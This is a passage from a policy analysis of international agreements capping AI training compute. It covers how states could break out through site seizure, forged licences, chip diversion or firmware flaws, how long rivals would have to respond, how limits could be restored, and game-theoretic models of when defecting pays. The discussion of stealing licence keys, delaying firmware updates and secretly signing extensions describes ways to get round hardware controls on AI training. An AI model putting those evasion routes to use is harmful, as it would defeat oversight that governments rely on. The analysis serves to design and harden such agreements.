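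Using a separate key for each batch of chips would reduce the number that one stolen key could unlock. A host that seized the whole site could still use all the chips, unless the chips also needed licences from abroad.

### What a warning is worth

It seems natural to think that a visible breakout is safer than a hidden one, because other governments can respond. How long they have is a matter of simple arithmetic:

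time to respond = execution + length of the run − time to detection

A negative result means the run ended before anyone knew about it. The next table covers three cases: a seizure that takes a week and that others notice at once, forged licences that take a day to use and a month to detect, and 1,000 diverted chips that take two weeks to install and that inspectors notice are missing after 30 days.

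| Route | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of 100,000 chips | 7 days | 65 days | 296 days |
| Forged licences for 100,000 chips | None (run ended 29 days before) | 29 days | 260 days |
| Diversion of 1,000 chips | None (run ended 4 days before) | Over 15 years | Decades |

For a run at the draft's limit, seizure is the only one of the three that gives any warning, and almost all of that warning comes from the week the host spends getting the machines to work. A well-prepared host might need only two days. Other governments could cut the site's power or bomb it within a week, but only if they had planned the attack and were willing to carry it out. Sanctions would be too slow. In this case, seizure is safer only if someone is ready to use force almost immediately.

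The advantage of visibility is clearest for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixty-five days would allow time for an ultimatum, some bargaining and then an attack, while 29 days would make these steps much more hurried. For a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the extra month hardly matters, because governments that could not agree on a response in 260 days would be unlikely to agree in 296. North Korea's neighbours, for example, had years between the expulsion of the inspectors and the first nuclear test, but did not prevent it.

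Most research on verification does not address what should happen after a violation is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not specify this, or what response would deter a violation. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are. After a seizure, such an agreement could save weeks of argument, which is more time than better cameras could save. It would help less after a key theft, because governments would first have to establish that a breakout had happened.

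Warning is also more useful when the chips are in one place. To stop a run at a single site, an attacker might need to disable only one substation. Stopping a run spread over 100 sites would take many more attacks, and with the newer training methods the surviving sites could continue training without the others. Twenty-nine days' notice of a dispersed run may therefore be less useful than a week's notice of a concentrated one.

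A government that breaks out openly has presumably concluded that nobody will stop it in time, so warnings will tend to come in the cases where they help least. This is another reason to doubt the value of visibility. However, the certainty of being seen should deter governments that fear a response, and tables of breakouts don't include the seizures this prevents.

A warned government could also start a forbidden run of its own. Daley describes an arrangement in which the United States and China would accept monitoring mainly to avoid being surprised by each other, and calls it a weaker bargain than a cap. If one of them seized a site and the other had as many chips and was as prepared, both might finish their runs at about the same time. A government that mainly fears falling behind would value the warning even if it could not stop its rival. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence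 no matter who builds it, so in their view a second run would make the breakout worse.

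## Restoring the limits after each kind of failure

Other governments that detect a breakout still have to end it. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that a country would fear being caught breaking an arms agreement only if it also feared the consequences. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished military responses that only restore the old balance of forces from those that also punish. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because cheating carries little risk if the worst a cheat can expect is a return to the old balance.

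In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) used "restoration" to mean returning to the situation that would have existed without an agreement. Restoring a limit on AI training means nearly the opposite, because it requires bringing the violator's chips back under the limit. A country that responds to a forbidden training run with one of its own may restore the balance, but it puts more chips outside the limit.

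### Recovering seized and diverted chips

Everyone knows where a seized site is, but inspectors can return only if the host lets them in or someone forces it to. They would then have to reinstall their cameras and meters and recount every chip. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors sometimes re-establish a plant's whole inventory after an ambiguous finding, which is slow and costly. At a data centre, inspectors would also have to reload the firmware and take some chips apart to look for alterations, because the host would have had weeks alone with them.

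Force could end the training run sooner than negotiation, but surviving chips might disappear from the bombed site. Negotiation avoids that risk. After North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States took 19 months to reach the deal that froze North Korea's plutonium plant. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental. The deal kept inspectors at the plant for eight years, so negotiation can restore a limit. But 19 months is about twice as long as even the 290-day run considered earlier.

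A host would also find it easiest to agree to restore the limits after it had finished training. It could then return the building, accept inspectors and ask for sanctions to end, while keeping the model. A quick, cooperative restoration might therefore mean only that the other governments had acted too late.

If the host denies that anything is wrong, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive inspection. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the host switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. That would stop undeclared work on declared chips without anyone having to prove it first. It would also stop the site's legitimate work, so governments would probably resist using it on weak evidence.

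Chips that have left a declared site are harder to recover because someone has to find them. Inspectors can at least use the register to check when they have recovered every chip known to be missing. If 1,000 chips are missing, the host must return 1,000 with the right serial numbers, and inspectors must confirm that they are genuine. However, the host may also have smuggled chips that were never on the register. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that discovering one secret data centre would make other governments wonder how many more there were. They suggest that the violator could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time.

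Another suggestion is to refuse operating licences to missing chips. If this worked, the chips would stop by themselves and nobody would need to find them. This is a good reason to license chips even in a consolidated regime, though the method fails if the host has also broken the licensing.

Waiting for missing chips to wear out would not solve the problem. If a tenth of 1,000 diverted chips failed each year, 729 would remain after three years. But if better training methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, those 729 could do work that would have taken nearly 20,000 chips at the start. An agreement that also slowed research into training methods would reduce this effect.

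### Repairing keys, firmware and silicon

The authorisers can replace a stolen licence-signing key within days, and engineers may be able to fix a firmware flaw within weeks. But neither fix restores the limits on the violator's own chips, because the violator can refuse to install it.

Firmware expiry dates put pressure only on owners who have not yet exploited the flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. If the flawed version lasted three months, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP before it expired, but if it lasted one month, they would get about halfway.

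An owner could also exploit the updating process. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays an update until its rivals have installed it, and is then the only one able to break the new rules. In another example, all the approving states sign stricter firmware, but one also secretly signs an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Chips could attest to their firmware version, but the state might claim that some had been lost in transit. Hardware that could not sign two conflicting versions might prevent this, though nobody has worked out the details.

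Other governments can therefore remotely repair everyone's chips except the violator's. To repair those, they need access to the buildings that house them, by consent or by force, as they would with a seized site. But here they may not know which buildings to enter.

Fixing a flaw in the silicon itself requires replacing the chips, perhaps 4 million of them. Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take at least four years to spread widely. Owners would also have to surrender the old chips, because a host that kept them alongside the new ones would have more computing power than before. If China came to make its own advanced chips, its factories would have to cooperate too.

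The parties could not leave millions of unprotected chips in use for four years. They could switch the chips off, which would be denial on a huge scale, or gather them in monitored sites. Forty sites of 100,000 chips each would hold 4 million. Consolidating the chips may therefore be the best fallback if an on-chip regime fails, but negotiating inspections during a crisis would be difficult. An on-chip agreement should settle the inspection rules, the register and the choice of sites in advance.

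Chips that technicians have altered by hand are cheaper to deal with, since there may be only a few thousand, but inspectors would still have to identify them. If a factory backdoor were discovered, the parties would have to replace the whole production run and find a supplier they trusted more.

### The models that remain

None of these repairs removes a model that the violator has already trained. The host could hand over a disk and promise that the disk held the only copy, but nobody could verify that promise. Ansari notes that nobody could recall the model if the host had published it.

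Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting models so that only approved chips can run them. This could keep a lawfully trained model from spreading, because a stolen copy would be useless without those chips. It would not help after a breakout in which the host disabled the chips' controls before training began, because the host would have kept the model unencrypted.

A finished model would also make the old limit less effective. According to Ansari, further training to adapt a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1 per cent is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100s could complete in 58 days. The host could also train a smaller model to imitate the finished one, which would take much less computation than training the smaller model without it. Even if the parties returned every known chip to its rack, the host could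 still build its next forbidden model with far fewer chips.

The honest parties might lower the limit, but this would restrict them as well. They might instead train an equivalent model themselves, which would restore the balance in Iklé's sense but abandon the limit. Iklé thought punishment deterred violations better than restoration did, and the argument is even stronger here because a violator that has lost the chips but kept the model still has an advantage.

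Punishment needs a coalition, however. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them directly. A government that saw an AI breakout as a quarrel between Washington and Beijing might likewise stay out of it, while one that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would feel threatened by a breakout anywhere.

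### When only one side is free

The enforcement processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could instead only report what a chip does. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on each approach. Under a verification agreement, the chips provide proof that their owners are complying but do not stop them from breaking the rules. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from all the approving states, or a large share of them.

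If a state breaks a verification agreement, its rivals can start training as soon as they find out, because their own chips are unrestricted. The violator's lead is therefore roughly as long as the violation went undetected.

If a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its chips from a ruleset, its rivals' chips stay locked. When the rivals find out, they could ask the approving states to sign new firmware, but the violator may be one of those states and can refuse. Otherwise they would have to find their own flaw or make new chips, which might take years. Aarne and Petrie fear that the violator could gain a substantial advantage by being the only state not bound by the rules, and they think this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. A year's head start would matter a great deal in a close race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States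 paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Verification removes the delay in responding, but it doesn't make a secret breakout easier to detect. A flaw that lets a state escape a ruleset might also let it forge its reports under a verification agreement. Its rivals would then be free to respond but wouldn't know they needed to. Verification's advantage is therefore largest for violations that inspectors, power meters or informants can reveal without relying on the chips.

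Aarne and Petrie also give the case for binding rules. Under a verification agreement, each side has large numbers of unrestricted chips, so one violation could start a sudden race in which both sides use methods they had banned as too dangerous. Under a ruleset, a state can't simply change its mind, but it could leave gradually by making unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. If the mechanism worked, the agreement could survive a change of government or a political crisis that would end a verification agreement in a day.

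They suggest that a ruleset might be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. They don't find that plausible at present. A large site could pass the MIRI draft's limit that quickly, but there is little reason to think a model of that size would be decisive. Overall, they judge that verification would probably be more stable, provided it addresses the risks that led to the agreement. This seems right for states that expect to respond to a violation by training their own models. It is less convincing for those who, like Scher and colleagues, think a second training run would make the breakout worse.

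The parties could weaken the veto by letting a majority sign repairs, but that majority could then write rules aimed at one rival. They could also sign a release in advance to free everyone's chips after a proven breach. That would close the gap between the violator and its rivals, but the release could itself be stolen, and using it would end the limit.

### When cheating first would pay

Aarne and Petrie test the stability of an agreement with a simple model of two states. If both comply, each gets a value of 1. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which strikes both states with probability P(doom). If there is no catastrophe, the first defector wins with probability P(W|D). Neither state gains by defecting first when:

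U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The left side is what a state can expect from defecting, and the right side is what it gets by complying. Setting P(W|D) to 1 shows that defection never pays, however likely the defector is to win, if P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from the condition. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, but the printed formula gives 67. If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75 per cent, but the printed formula gives 25, which would make a dangerous agreement look safe.

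If, for example, winning is worth 1.5, a first defector who wins 75 per cent of the time can expect 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe. Defection stops being worthwhile when 1.125 × (1 − P(doom)) falls below 1, which requires a chance of catastrophe above about 11 per cent. If the defector wins 90 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe must exceed about 26 per cent. The next table gives the chance needed under other assumptions.

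| First defector's chance of winning | Winning worth 1.5, losing 0 | Winning worth 2, losing 0 | Winning worth 1.5, losing 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None needed | Anything above 0% | None needed |
| 75% | 11% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% | 28% |

A hypothetical example shows why one-sided failures matter. Suppose two governments both put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent. If a violation is quickly detected and answered, the first defector might win 55 per cent of the time, which would not make defection worthwhile. If its rivals' chips stay locked for a year, that figure might rise to 90 per cent, which would. Governments with the same fears and ambitions could therefore keep an agreement that allows a quick response but break one that leaves rivals locked for a year.

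The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that a state would set it between 2 and 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Giving defeat some value, as in the last column, makes defection more tempting.

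The condition also assumes that each state trusts the other to comply. Suppose that whoever defects first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and that the race is even if both defect at once. Compliance is then worth 1 if the rival complies and 0.3 if it has already defected, while defection is worth 0.9 and 0.6 in those cases. A state would do better to defect if it saw more than a one-in-four chance that its rival had already done so. Suspicion that a key had been stolen could therefore be enough to end an agreement that met the condition.

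The difficulty of finding a flaw also doesn't deter a state from looking for one. If an unsuccessful search takes few resources and nobody notices it, the state can look for years and decide later whether to use what it finds. The parties would have to detect and punish failed attempts to deter the search.

Fear of catastrophe discourages a state from cheating, but it can also discourage the injured state from responding. Aarne and Petrie assume that the injured state always joins the race, so greater danger makes both states more cautious. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) lets the injured state choose. In one version of the model, a race started at the beginning of a pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. For the first six months, the leading state would rather let its rival advance than join such a race, so its threat to respond does not deter the rival.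 Gan's assumption seems more realistic, because a government would still have to decide whether to make a dangerous situation worse.

Gan's model also shows that a delayed response could shorten an agreement or rule it out. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, and the agreement can hold as long as the leader has at least 6.9 months to detect cheating and respond. Computing power doubles every six months, so the follower could catch up faster the longer the pause lasted, and the agreement could hold for only 18.9 months. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, that would fall to 10.9 months. A delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start, and locked chips could easily cause a delay that long. Gan chose the national values as illustrations, though, and an agreement that let factories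 only replace old chips would stop most of the growth that shortens the time available.

Aarne and Petrie's model can also be applied to restoration. Suppose a host has finished its run and now expects to win 90 per cent of the time. At an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would no longer want to return to the old agreement. Its rivals could offer concessions that raised the value of compliance from 1 to 1.2, which would be just about enough, but other governments would notice that the violator had been rewarded.

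### Who gains power

A host that seizes a site gains the computing power inside it, including any chips that belong to foreigners. Countries without large data centres would lose any chips they had sent there to be monitored. The host's new power is visible and tied to a building, so other governments know whom to bargain with and what to threaten. The host also has some influence before it seizes the site, because foreigners who depend on the site know this could happen.

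Whoever holds the licensing keys has power over chips in other countries. Ansari warns that many states would refuse to let one authority disable their chips remotely, because it could use that power as leverage in unrelated disputes. Sharing the authority changes who can abuse it. Aarne and Petrie consider three states whose firmware will expire unless they sign an extension. If two signatures are needed, two states can threaten to withhold theirs, which would lock down the third's chips along with their own. If one signature is enough, no state can be threatened this way, but any state can keep its own chips running under old rules.

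Once a thief steals a key, the authorisers can still stop every honest owner's chips by withholding licences, but they can no longer stop the thief's. Suspending all licences would therefore increase the thief's advantage.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to give key holders less power. A few of a country's own chips would approve its licences, while its rivals monitored every message to and from those chips. The rivals would learn of each licence but could not refuse it. This would make the scheme more acceptable to countries that import their chips, but the scheme could no longer stop a violation.

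A state that has secretly freed its chips from a ruleset gains the most, because nobody knows to oppose it. It could refuse to sign its rivals' updates, which would lock down their chips while its own kept running. It could even campaign for stricter rules, knowing they would bind only its rivals. If a company or security service found the flaw and told nobody, it could train models that its own government could not.
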